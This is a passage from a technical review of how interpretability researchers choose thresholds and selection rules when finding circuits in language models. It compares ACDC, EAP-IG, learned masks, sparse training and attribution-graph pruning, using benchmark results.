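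The reference circuits also depend on which edges researchers choose to count. Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as groups of heads, so Conmy and colleagues had to choose the edges themselves. They connected every head in one group to every head in the next, and added all the connections between those heads and the MLP blocks. For Greater-Than, they left out many edges into the queries of the middle-layer heads, because these would have made up more than half of the circuit. A different convention would have changed the AUC of every method, even if the search results stayed the same.

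With everything else ablated, the 37 edges of the docstring reference circuit give an average logit difference of −1.6, so a wrong completion scores higher on average than the correct one. The researchers who proposed those edges did not have the software to test them. ACDC's 34-edge circuit closely resembles the reference and does about as badly. The 258-edge circuit does the task, but most of its edges count as errors because they are not in the reference. ACDC's AUC of 0.98 on this task therefore measures agreement with an earlier hypothesis, and a researcher who chose τ to maximize that agreement would get a circuit that cannot do the task. Conmy and colleagues warn that the reference circuits probably include unnecessary edges and miss important ones.

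They also ran a test that needs no reference circuit, plotting KL divergence against the number of edges for induction in a two-layer model. With zero ablation, ACDC found all the best circuits with more than 20 edges. As a check, they repeated the searches on models with scrambled weights, which have no induction circuit. HISP and Subnetwork Probing could still lower the divergence on these models with zero ablation, which suggests that a good curve can partly reflect a method's ability to fit any network.

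### A method that reported robust settings

In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, O'Neill and Bui (2024) proposed a method that they found much less sensitive to its settings. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a vector from a few active features.

1. Record the output of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small on prompts that call for the task and on corrupted versions that have no correct answer.
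2. Train the autoencoder on ten of these examples, with a penalty λ on the activity of its features.
3. Label each head's output on each prompt with the feature that responds most strongly.
4. For each head, count the features that appear only on the task prompts. Rescale the counts with a softmax function, so that they add up to 1 across heads, and keep the heads above a threshold θ.

The penalty λ acts on features inside the autoencoder, not on edges as the λ of a learned mask does. Only θ directly determines what stays in the circuit.

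O'Neill and Bui trained 100 autoencoders with different numbers of features and values of λ, and scored them against the hand-found circuits. As both settings increased, the AUC did not drop significantly on IOI or docstrings and dropped slightly on Greater-Than. To test θ, they used the F1 score, which combines the share of kept heads that are in the hand-found circuit with the share of that circuit's heads that the method keeps. F1 peaked at about the same θ on IOI and Greater-Than, and they suggest that one value might work for any circuit.

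The first result is weaker than it may look because the AUC already covers every value of θ. A stable AUC means that the reference heads keep ranking above the others, but not that the same heads pass a fixed cutoff. The second result uses a fixed cutoff but comes from only two tasks. A fixed θ is also unlikely to transfer to larger models because the rescaled scores sum to 1. The average score is 0.007 with 144 heads and would be 0.0008 with 1,200, so the same θ would be far stricter.

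When O'Neill and Bui tested how well their circuits perform, they chose the θ with the highest F1, which requires a reference circuit to compute. On IOI this gave 40 heads, at least 14 of which are not in Wang and colleagues' circuit. The 40-head circuit's logit difference was 3.62, close to the full model's 3.55. O'Neill and Bui's method recovers known heads over a wide range of autoencoder settings, but there is little evidence yet about how to set θ for a behaviour that nobody has studied.

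### Averaging over circuit sizes

Mueller and colleagues designed their benchmark, MIB, so that the choice of cutoff would not affect comparisons between methods. Each method has to supply circuits of up to ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. The benchmark computes the faithfulness f of each circuit, using the version that subtracts a baseline, so that 0 means no better than ablating everything and 1 means the same logit difference as the full model. If C_k is the circuit that contains a share k of the edges, the two scores are

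CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, for k from 0 to 1

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, rewards circuits that do the task well, even if they do it better than the model. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, penalizes any departure from the model in either direction, so 0 is best. These are the CMD scores on IOI, with ablation by corrupted prompts; dashes mark combinations that were too expensive to run:

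| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Exact ablation of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

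Across all the tasks, which also include arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average. Exact ablation came first on GPT-2 small but did badly on Qwen, even though EAP and EAP-IG only approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have given it too few prompts, and note that the effects of single ablations may not predict the effect of ablating many edges together. Using the same type of ablation as the benchmark also helped. On GPT-2 small, EAP scored 0.03 with corrupted prompts, which the benchmark uses, and 0.29 with averages (lower is better).

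The ranking changes on a small model that the researchers trained to implement a known, simplified IOI circuit, which let them compute an AUC against the true edges. EAP-IG with blended activations scored highest, at 0.81. The version with blended inputs, which was the best on average elsewhere, scored 0.71, slightly below plain EAP at 0.73. Exact ablation scored 0.28, below the 0.44 for random scores.

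Averaging over circuit sizes lets researchers rank methods without choosing a cutoff, but very large circuits get most of the weight. The benchmark estimates each area by joining the ten points with straight lines, which gives a weight of 0.40 to the circuit with half of the edges, 0.25 to the full model and 0.20 to the circuit with a fifth of the edges. All the circuits with up to 1% of the edges (about 325 in GPT-2 small) have a combined weight of 0.014. With these weights, a method that recovered nothing until it had kept every edge would get a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, the same scores as the random baseline on GPT-2 small.

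A method can therefore have the better score and still be the worse choice at the size a researcher wants. Suppose method A recovers nothing up to 5% of the edges and matches the model from 10% upward. Method B matches the model at every size except 20% and 50%, where its faithfulness is 0.85. Method A has a CMD of 0.07 and method B has 0.09, so A ranks higher, although only B finds a working circuit with 1% of the edges. Researchers also can't use either score to decide which size to report.

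### Different rules for the same scores

The benchmark separates scoring from selection, so researchers can hold the scores fixed and change only the selection rule. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) did this in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* with EAP-IG scores on three models, using the greedy search as their baseline.

The largest effect in their results comes from how they treated negative scores, which they did not set out to test. Following the benchmark, they ranked edges by signed score when measuring CPR and by absolute score when measuring CMD. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the greedy search had a CPR of 2.49 with signed scores, so on average its circuits preferred the correct name about two and a half times as strongly as the full model did. When the same scores were ranked by absolute value, the same search had a CMD of 0.03, so its circuits stayed close to the model. The pattern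 was the same on Gemma-2, with a CPR of 5.6 and a CMD of 0.07.

Nikankin and colleagues proposed three changes to the greedy search. The first is a bootstrap filter, which drops edges with unstable scores. They drew ten random samples of the prompts, with replacement, and scored every edge on each sample. On IOI in GPT-2 small, 9.1% of the edges with non-negligible scores had a positive score on some samples and a negative one on others. The filter keeps an edge only if the interval

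mean ± 1.96 × standard deviation ÷ √10

lies entirely on one side of a cutoff. This is more lenient than an ordinary 95% interval, because the standard deviation across bootstrap samples already estimates the uncertainty of the score, and dividing it by √10 makes the interval about three times too narrow. An edge with a mean of 0.010 and a standard deviation of 0.010 gets an interval from 0.004 to 0.016 and passes a cutoff of zero. The ordinary interval would run from −0.010 to 0.030, and the edge would fail.

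The second change is a quota that reserves a share of the circuit for positive edges. If the scores are 0.9, −0.8, −0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 and the circuit can have four edges, ranking by absolute value selects the first four, two of which are negative. With a 75% quota, the three positive edges are selected first, and the fourth is the edge that scored −0.8.

The third change replaces the greedy search with an integer linear program, which looks for the set of at most k edges with the highest total score. Every component except the model's input and output must have both an incoming and an outgoing edge. In the earlier example with four routes, the direct edges scored 0.5 and 0.3, and head A had an incoming edge of 0.9 and an outgoing edge of 0.2. With k = 3, the greedy search takes 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then discards the last because head A has no incoming edge. The integer program takes 0.5, 0.9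 and 0.2, which form two complete routes with a total score of 1.6, compared with 0.8 for the greedy search.

The table shows each change separately, on the validation data. Lower CMD and higher CPR are better. The quota applies only to CMD.

| Model and task | CMD, greedy | CMD, bootstrap | CMD, quota | CMD, integer program | CPR, greedy | CPR, bootstrap | CPR, integer program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
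| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.041 | 0.097 | 0.022 | 0.037 | 2.93 | 3.19 | 2.92 |
| Qwen-2.5, IOI | 0.025 | 0.285 | 0.022 | 0.024 | 2.26 | 2.62 | 2.19 |
| Gemma-2, IOI | 0.056 | 0.035 | 0.061 | 0.065 | 5.44 | 5.61 | 5.35 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 0.140 | 0.326 | 0.148 | 0.135 | 1.24 | 1.25 | 1.38 |
| Gemma-2, multiple choice | 0.123 | 0.091 | 0.106 | 0.125 | 1.82 | 1.91 | 1.82 |
| Gemma-2, science questions | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.055 | 0.048 | 1.92 | 1.98 | 1.92 |

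The bootstrap filter raised CPR in all six cases, by between 1% and 16%. It improved Gemma-2's CMD on two tasks but made Qwen-2.5's CMD on IOI eleven times worse. The quota nearly halved GPT-2 small's CMD but worsened CMD in three of the other cases. The integer program slightly improved CMD on GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5 and slightly worsened it on Gemma-2.

For the final test, Nikankin and colleagues combined the integer program with the quota to optimize CMD, and with the bootstrap filter to optimize CPR. Each combination beat the greedy search in four of six cases. The largest gain was for Qwen-2.5 on IOI, where CPR rose from 2.27 to 2.51. The CMD gains were tiny. On GPT-2 small, for example, CMD fell from 0.0308 to 0.0294. On the validation data, adding the quota to the integer program changed the result only for Gemma-2 on IOI and multiple choice, the same two cases where this combination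 did worse than the greedy search in the final test.

Most of these differences are too small to support a general preference for one rule. The multiple-choice task has only 50 validation and 50 test questions. Between those two sets, the greedy search's CMD moved from 0.123 to 0.088 on Gemma-2 and from 0.140 to 0.185 on Qwen-2.5, which is more than ten times the difference between the rules on the test set. Raising the number of bootstrap samples from 5 to 15 also lowered CPR from 1.39 to 1.08 for Qwen-2.5 on the multiple-choice task.

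The choice between top-n and greedy selection may matter more, although neither study compared them under controlled conditions. Mueller and colleagues used top-n for EAP-IG and reported a CPR of 1.85 on GPT-2 small and 3.20 on Gemma-2 for IOI. The greedy baseline of Nikankin and colleagues scored 2.49 and 5.62 on the same public test data. Its CMD was worse than the benchmark's in most cases, for example 0.185 against 0.08 for Qwen-2.5 on multiple choice. Other differences between the set-ups may explain part of this gap.

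Nikankin and colleagues found that the integer program's circuits had much higher total scores than the greedy search's but were not much more faithful. They take this as a sign that the scores themselves are the limiting factor. Each score holds only if the rest of the model is intact, so a higher total need not mean a better circuit.

### ACDC and EAP-IG at the same size

The benchmark's results don't include ACDC. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares ACDC directly with EAP-IG on five Pythia language models, as part of a study of whether circuits change with how common the input words are. The models had to copy a token. Each prompt contains six words, then ten unrelated words, then the first five words again, and the correct next word is the sixth.

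With no reference circuit, they swept τ through 11 values from 0.01 down to 0.000001 and plotted KL divergence against circuit size. They discarded any threshold if another gave a circuit that was both smaller and closer to the model, filtered the rest by accuracy, divergence and size, and had a person choose from what remained. The chosen values ranged from 0.00025 to 0.0016 depending on the model. For the 410-million-parameter model, they chose 0.00025 on this task but 0.0016 on subject–verb agreement, so a value of τ that suits one task may not suit another even in the same model. Near the chosen values, raising τ by one step, a factor of 2.5, made the circuit 26% to 44% smaller.

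Bayat Makou and colleagues then took the same number of top-ranked edges from EAP-IG and measured how often each circuit's most likely token was the correct one:

| Pythia model | Share of edges in ACDC circuit | ACDC accuracy | EAP-IG accuracy, same size | Size at which EAP-IG reached half the model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 30.9% | 42% | 24% | 1.5 times |
| 160M | 12.3% | 92% | 15% | 2 times |
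| 410M | 4.4% | 96% | 9% | 3 times |
| 1B | 9.1% | 93% | 6% | 3 times |
| 1.4B | 2.8% | 88% | 2% | 5 times |

In the four larger models, the EAP-IG circuits recovered 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while the ACDC circuits recovered 79–99%. In the 160M model, the two methods' circuits still had a Jaccard overlap of 0.42, which for circuits of equal size means that they shared about 59% of their edges.

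Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to the selection rule, since the top-ranked edges may not connect into a working circuit. Their comparison does not isolate this cause, because ACDC also measures effects differently, testing each edge after it has removed others. Running a greedy search on the same EAP-IG scores would help separate these two possible causes. The comparison also somewhat favours ACDC, because the researchers chose the circuit sizes from ACDC's sweep, at points where its circuits worked well.

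These results seem to conflict with the benchmark, where EAP-IG did best on average. The weight the benchmark gives to large circuits explains only part of the difference. A method that recovered nothing at 5% of the edges would have a CMD of at least 0.04 from that size alone. EAP-IG scored 0.01 to 0.03 on some models, so its IOI circuits there already worked at sizes where its copying circuits in Pythia failed. The two studies used different models, tasks and measures of success. On IOI, the benchmark measures the logit difference between two names, and a circuit gets partial credit for recovering some of it. In the copying test, the correct token must score higher than every other token in a vocabulary of about 50,000, and a circuit that ranks it second gets no credit.

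## Experiments with learned masks and sparse models

Learned masks can give much more faithful circuits than ACDC or EAP at the same size. Bhaskar and colleagues compared the methods on IOI prompts from 30 templates. With 96.6% of GPT-2 small's edges removed, the KL divergence was 0.25 for Edge Pruning, 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for EAP. But the edges a learned mask keeps depend on the random seed as well as the sparsity setting.

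### Repeating a mask with new seeds

Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning with 12 different seeds on each of three tasks. They aimed to remove 97.5% of the edges for IOI, 99.0% for Greater-Than and 97.0% for gendered pronouns, where the model has to continue "So Evan is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". The circuits' size and KL divergence barely changed from seed to seed, but their edges changed much more. Across the 66 pairs of circuits for each task, the Jaccard overlap between edges was generally between 0.5 and 0.7.

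Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of J share a fraction 2J ÷ (1 + J) of their edges. These runs therefore shared about 67% to 82%. An IOI circuit at this target has about 810 edges, so 140 to 270 of them would be missing from another run's circuit. The overlap is still far above the chance level of 0.013.

Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that some components may be vital and others redundant, but redundancy probably explains only part of the variation. Chen and colleagues' two-way test, described earlier, removed about 90 unmatched edges per pair of 1,000-edge IOI circuits. At that size, a pair with an overlap of 0.5 to 0.7 has 350 to 670 unmatched edges, so the redundancy their test detects would account for about a quarter of them at most. Many of the others may be edges whose benefit roughly equals the penalty for keeping them, so small differences in training determine whether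 they stay.

These figures are a baseline for comparing sparsity settings. If a researcher changes the target slightly and gets an overlap of 0.6, the seed alone could have produced that overlap. Bhaskar and colleagues used one target per task, so their test does not show whether sparser circuits overlap more or less across seeds.

They also took one circuit per task and ablated each of its edges twice, once in the full model and once in the circuit. Every edge that was important in the full model was also important in the circuit. Some edges had no effect in the full model but a small one in the circuit, perhaps because the mask had removed their backups.

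### How researchers set the penalty

Edge Pruning also has a target for the share of whole components to switch off. Bhaskar and colleagues set it between 0.68 and 0.72 on these tasks after a few pilot runs, and they expect a fuller search would improve the results.

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, also relied on preliminary runs. Their method puts gates on attention blocks, heads, MLP blocks and single neurons, and minimizes

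(1 − λ) · (KL divergence + task loss) + λ · (expected number of open gates, rescaled)

The task loss penalizes the circuit if the correct answer's logit does not exceed the wrong one's by a set margin. Haider and colleagues chose λ separately for each task and model, with values from 0.7 to 0.95. Across that range, the weight of the gate penalty relative to the other losses, λ ÷ (1 − λ), increases about eightfold, from 2.3 to 19.

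Haider and colleagues also varied λ on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, measuring accuracy, KL divergence and the share of parameters removed. Task performance was stable up to a λ of 0.975 for GPT-2 and about 0.85 for Llama, then fell sharply. Expressed as the ratio λ/(1 − λ), these limits are 39 and about 5.7. They conclude that the best λ depends on the model but is fairly stable across tasks.

The sweep did not measure how much the circuits at different values of λ overlap, so the flat accuracy curve does not show that the same components remain. Haider and colleagues give only the range of λ for their main circuits, not the value for each one or the rule for choosing among the preliminary runs. A reader therefore cannot tell how close a given circuit is to the point where performance collapses. They found that the surviving heads were highly consistent across five seeds, but they checked this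 only for IOI on Llama-3.2-1B.

The penalty's effect also depends on what it counts. Haider and colleagues compared their IOI circuit in GPT-2 with one from Edge Pruning:

| | Edge Pruning | Node pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Heads removed | 43% | 76% |
| MLP blocks removed | 0% | 50% |
| Edges removed | 94.8% | 93.7% |
| KL divergence | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Logit difference | 3.6 | 5.0 |

The node-pruned circuit has far fewer components than the Edge Pruning circuit but slightly more edges, on the cautious assumption that all its remaining components are connected. It has no components in layers 2 and 4 (counting from zero), whereas the Edge Pruning circuit has heads in every layer. Both circuits choose the correct name about 95% of the time, but analysts using the two methods could disagree about which layers the task needs.

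The type of ablation matters too, because the program weighs the penalty λ for keeping a component against the damage from ablating it. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage. Ablating a component deletes information about the prompt, and the replacement value can also distort the computation in later components, for example by making them respond as they would to a different prompt. To limit the second kind, Li and Janson replace the component's output with the constant that gives the lowest average loss, which they find by gradient descent.

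On IOI in GPT-2 small, the median component's loss under optimal ablation was 33% of its loss under mean ablation, 18% of its loss under resample ablation, and 11% of its loss under zero ablation. Removing a component might raise the loss by 0.03 under mean ablation but only 0.01 under optimal ablation. With a penalty of 0.02, a mask would keep that component under mean ablation and drop it under optimal ablation. Li and Janson report smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier ablation methods gave. Some of that reduction in size may come from optimal ablation raising the loss less, rather than from a better choice of edges.

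### Training the model to be sparse

A mask does not change the model's weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead trained transformers in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They trained the models on Python code in the usual way, except that after every update they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually kept a smaller share of the weights. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

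They then looked for circuits on 20 simple tasks with two possible completions, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. The circuits are made of much smaller units than in most circuit work. A node is one neuron, one attention channel, or one place where a component reads from or writes to a single channel of the residual stream, and an edge is one nonzero weight. To prune the model, they trained a mask over the nodes to minimize task loss plus circuit size, and fixed each removed node at its average value over the training text.

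Gao and colleagues set the cutoff by performance, reporting the smallest circuit they found with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 for the correct completion. When they varied this target, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller at any given loss than circuits in a dense model that predicted text equally well. Reaching a lower loss required more edges in both models.

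With the total number of parameters fixed, models with sparser weights had smaller circuits but were worse at predicting text. Making a model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant made its circuits smaller and its predictions better. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early MLP block computes whether a token contains an opening quotation mark and which kind, and an attention head in layer 10 copies the kind of mark to the end of the string. The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have only 41 edges in total, including the 9 in the circuit. Gao and colleagues found that, across their tasks, the circuits worked with the rest of the model ablated, and that ablating only the circuits' nodes badly damaged the model's performance.

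Another circuit averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding tokens to determine whether to close a nested list with one bracket or two. If the model works this way, a longer list should dilute the average and cause errors. The full, unpruned model did make these errors, as did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence for the circuit than a low task loss, because pruning had not optimized the circuit for the longer lists.

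### Interpretable circuits that misdescribe the model

A pruned circuit can be small, easy to interpret and accurate on its task but still work differently from the original model. In 2026, a researcher repeated the weight-sparse experiments on models trained on simple stories and found several such circuits. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits than the dense one, as Gao and colleagues had reported, although on one of the three tasks only two sparse models did. The researcher mostly used zero ablation because it usually gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation.

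One test used a nonsense version of a pronoun task, which the model had no reason to have learned. In the ordinary version, the model had to continue a sentence about a named person with "he" or "she". In the nonsense version, the correct word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate on the nonsense version. The ordinary version needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss. Since pruning can find a circuit for a behaviour the model doesn't have, it can also find the wrong circuit for one it does have.

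In the circuit for the ordinary pronoun task, the mask removed every node that controls where the one remaining head attends. This head attends strongly to the name in the full model but equally to every token in the circuit. The circuit can still perform the task because its remaining nodes respond strongly only to names. Other nodes changed roles. One separated questions from statements in a pruned model but not in the original.

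The researcher also tested whether circuits gave the right answers on new kinds of prompt. In a simplified IOI task, the model must continue "when Mia was at the store, Leo urged" with "her", to match the first name. The pruning prompts always paired a male name with a female one, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. Only the first rule works when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of such prompts. Of 100 pruning runs with different seeds, 77 reached a loss below 0.15, but many of the resulting circuits gave almost no probability to the correct pronoun when the genders matched. Runs with the same settings and similar scores therefore found circuits that behaved in opposite ways.

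Layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream vector before it enters a component, may cause part of the problem. Pruning shortens this vector, so the last normalization step enlarges what is left. A few nodes that push weakly towards the correct answer can then determine the output. When the researcher fixed the scaling at the full model's values, the circuits needed many more nodes. Fixing the scaling also improved the circuits' answers on same-gender prompts in a larger model but made them worse in a smaller one.

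Another researcher, who had seen similar results in other pruned graphs, replied that the search can also choose ablations whose errors cancel. Suppose a model's output is c + p − q, and that c = 1, p = 3 and q = 3 on the task prompts, so the output is 1. Setting both p and q to zero leaves it at 1, so a mask can keep only c with no error. But removing only p would change the output to −2, and removing only q would change it to 4. On a different prompt with c = 1, p = 3 and q = 1, the model's output would be 3 and the circuit's would still be 1.

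The usual faithfulness test, which ablates all nodes outside the circuit at once, would not detect this problem. The proposed remedy is to ablate random subsets of those nodes, or subsets that an adversary chooses to do the most damage. In the example, ablating a subset that contains p but not q would expose the error. The adversary has to use the same subset for a whole batch of prompts, because otherwise it could exploit noise in individual prompts and break faithful circuits too.

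This criticism applies to the pruning method more than to sparse training. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) supports that distinction by reporting that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, unlike in dense models. The critic also studied different models and mostly used zero ablation, whereas Gao and colleagues used mean ablation. The critic thinks mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though the circuit for the pronoun task would have needed about 100 more nodes. But Gao and colleagues' ablation tests don't rule out the same faults, since a node can be necessary in the full model and still do something different in the pruned one.

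### Sparse training and prompt templates

Ordinary models often use different edges for different wordings of the same task. If sparse training made a model reuse one mechanism for every wording, its circuits would depend less on the choice of prompts. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) tested this on Gao and colleagues' models with two coding tasks, choosing between quotation marks and choosing between "else" and "elif". They scored edges with a variant of EAP-IG that weights each gradient by how much the activation changes at that step, then compared the circuits for different templates.

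The overlap between templates rose substantially as the models became sparser, but so did the overlap between the two tasks, which reached about the same level as the overlap between the quotation-mark templates. If sparse training had merged the templates' mechanisms, the overlap within a task should have risen more than the overlap between tasks. Wu and colleagues suggest that the sparser models may instead use the same few neurons for several purposes. They found that the models still used different circuits for different templates, so sparse training does not remove the need to vary the prompts.

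### Pruning and retraining together

A less drastic approach is to take an existing model and adjust it to perform one behaviour with fewer edges. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, does this with an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model, while the original weights stay fixed. Each round has four steps:

1. Score the remaining edges with EAP-IG and remove the lowest-scoring 30%.
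2. Train the adapter for up to 500 steps so that the circuit's output matches the original model's.
3. Accept the cut if accuracy on separate prompts is within 0.05 of the full graph's and the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, has risen by no more than 5%.
4. Otherwise, go back to the last accepted circuit and try a cut half as large, down to a minimum of 5%.

Senthil Kumar used the two tolerances instead of a sparsity penalty and kept them the same for every task and model. The procedure uses fixed limits because accuracy tends to stay flat for many rounds and then collapse after a single cut. A penalty could allow that cut in exchange for a smaller circuit, but the fixed limits require the procedure to undo it.

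Senthil Kumar tested four tasks on eight models. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the condensed circuit was smaller than the EAP-IG circuit of the unmodified model at comparable accuracy, by an average factor of 8.1. Running the same loop without training the adapter gave larger circuits in 29 of 32 combinations, by an average factor of 7.4, so most of the reduction came from changing the model. In GPT-2 small, the median IOI circuit had 58 edges. That figure is not comparable with the edge counts from ACDC or Edge Pruning, because all the heads in a layer share one input in this graph, which has only 2,041 edges.

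The results varied by task. The table compares the condensed circuits with those found by EAP-IG and with each other across three random seeds. The last column covers the circuits small enough for Senthil Kumar to test every subset of their edges.

| Task | Times smaller than EAP-IG | Median overlap between seeds | Circuits with no smaller faithful subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 17.7 | 0.53 | 2 of 7 |
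| Subject–verb agreement | 5.1 | 0.68 | none small enough to test |
| Induction | 18.2 | 0.83 | 6 of 6 |
| Docstring | 2.7 | 0.76 | 3 of 6 |

Circuit size could vary widely between seeds even with a fixed tolerance. For IOI on Llama-3.2-3B, the three seeds gave circuits of 8 to 267 edges. Even if the largest circuit contained every edge of the smallest, their overlap would be only 0.03. The limit that stopped the pruning also differed between tasks. On docstrings, accuracy stayed at 100% until the perplexity limit ended the run, so the size of those circuits does not show how few edges the task needs.

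The circuits describe the adapted models, which are close but not identical to the originals. They gave the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of test prompts. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the condensed circuit had 24 heads, 17 of which are also in Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit. It is sufficient for the task but incomplete, because it leaves out three of the eight backup name movers that the original model can use.

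Senthil Kumar also tried a sparsity penalty, training the gates and the adapter together and testing 5 to 16 settings for each combination of task and model. On IOI in GPT-2 small, this found a circuit of 5 edges, compared with 58 from the loop, but only 2 of the 16 settings met both tolerances. On induction in Gemma-3-1B, the best circuit found with the penalty had 213 edges, compared with 3 from the loop. In 20 of the 32 combinations, no setting gave a valid circuit. A wider search might have done better, but with a penalty, the size of the circuit depended heavily on the settings tried.

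### When a small circuit is minimal

Nineteen of the 96 condensed circuits had 13 edges or fewer, so Senthil Kumar could test every subset of each. Eleven were exactly minimal, meaning no smaller subset stayed within the accuracy tolerance. Seven others had one to three unnecessary edges, and the last needed only 3 of its 12 edges.

Testing edges one at a time does not show whether they can be removed together. In the condensed IOI circuits, a median of only 15% of the edges lowered accuracy by 0.05 or more when removed alone. Removing the other 85% together could still lower it that much, because in every circuit where Senthil Kumar ablated edges in pairs, at least one pair had a joint effect that differed from the sum of its separate effects.

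Circuits found with a sparsity penalty need the same check, even if training finds the best solution for its λ. Suppose a 12-edge circuit has a divergence of 0.04, and 3 of its edges alone give 0.10. The total loss is the divergence plus λ times the number of edges. With λ = 0.005, the losses are 0.100 for the 12-edge circuit and 0.115 for the 3-edge one, so training returns all 12 edges. With λ = 0.01, they are 0.16 and 0.13, so it returns 3. If a researcher would accept any divergence below 0.15, both circuits are good enough, and the 12-edge one is minimal only in the sense that, at the lower λ, its extra edges reduce the divergence by more than they add to the penalty.

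Most published circuits have too many edges for the exhaustive test. When Senthil Kumar matched the 19 small circuits with equally accurate ones from the unmodified models, the smallest match had 68 edges, which have about 3 × 10²⁰ subsets.

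## Pruning thresholds in graphs of learned features

Most of the circuits described so far consist of attention heads, MLP blocks or neurons. Researchers can also build circuits from learned features, which are activation patterns that a separately trained network finds in the model. A feature often responds to something a person can name, such as mentions of Copenhagen. Typically, at most a few hundred features are active at each token, but even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges between them. That is too many to read, so researchers prune the graph before interpreting it.

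### How researchers build and prune an attribution graph

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced the version of this method that later studies build on. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a network that predicts the outputs of a model's MLP blocks from a small number of active features. They then run the model on one prompt and draw an attribution graph for it. The nodes are the features active at each token position, the input tokens, the most likely output tokens, and error nodes, which represent what the transcoder failed to predict. The weight of an edge is the direct effect of one node on another. To make these effects additive, the method fixes the attention patterns at their values for the prompt, so the graph does not explain why a head attends where it does.

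They prune the graph in four steps:

1. Replace each edge weight with its absolute value, and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1.
2. Compute each node's influence on the output. The strength of a path is the product of its rescaled weights, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output.
3. Sort the nodes by influence and keep the smallest set that accounts for 80% of the total.
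4. Recompute influence on the remaining graph. Score each edge by its rescaled weight times the influence of the node it enters, and keep the smallest set that accounts for 98% of the total.

If A is the matrix of rescaled weights, the sum over all paths is

A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Suppose the output receives +3 from feature X and −1 from feature Y. Their absolute weights, rescaled to sum to 1, are 0.75 and 0.25. If feature Z supplies half of X's input and all of Y's, its influence is 0.5 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.25 = 0.625, so Z appears responsible for most of the output. With the signs restored, Z adds 1.5 through X and subtracts 1 through Y, a net effect of 0.5 on an output of 2. Influence adds up the strength of a node's paths to the output regardless of sign, so it can differ a good deal from the effect of removing the node.

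A fixed percentage threshold also does not fix the number of nodes kept. If ten nodes have influence shares of 0.50, 0.20, 0.12, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, the first three reach 82%, so the rule keeps three. If all ten have a share of 0.10, it keeps eight.

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, saw this effect in FLUX.1 schnell, a text-to-image model that processes text and image in two parallel streams. They built 86 graphs, each explaining the activity of one feature in one stream, and pruned them at thresholds of 80% for nodes and 98% for edges.

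| Median per graph | Image-stream targets | Text-stream targets |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes before pruning | 900 | 1,010 |
| Nodes after pruning | 310 | 493 |
| Edges after pruning | 16,297 | 61,240 |

Mazur and colleagues attribute the difference to the image stream, where a few features have most of the influence. Pruning widened the average gap between a target's value and the sum of the edges into it by similar amounts, 4.5 percentage points for image targets and 4 for text targets. The percentage therefore roughly controlled how much each graph lost, while the number of nodes varied. A larger graph at the same threshold may only mean that influence is more evenly spread, so it is weak evidence of a more complicated mechanism.

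An 80% threshold can refer to different rules. Mazur and colleagues applied it to each stream separately, because a single cutoff for both could remove whole layers of one stream. The pruned graph also depends on how much of the graph was built before pruning. When they raised the limit on how many features their program traces inputs for from 500 to 1,500 on 30 targets, the average pruned graph grew from 317 nodes to 652, although the pruning percentages stayed the same. The correlation between the graph's predictions and measured ablation effects rose only from 0.66 to 0.69.

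### Where the default percentages come from

Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds "arbitrary". They chose them by hand, to preserve important paths while keeping the graphs small enough to interpret. They show the effect of the node threshold on one prompt, in which the model has to complete an acronym:

| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
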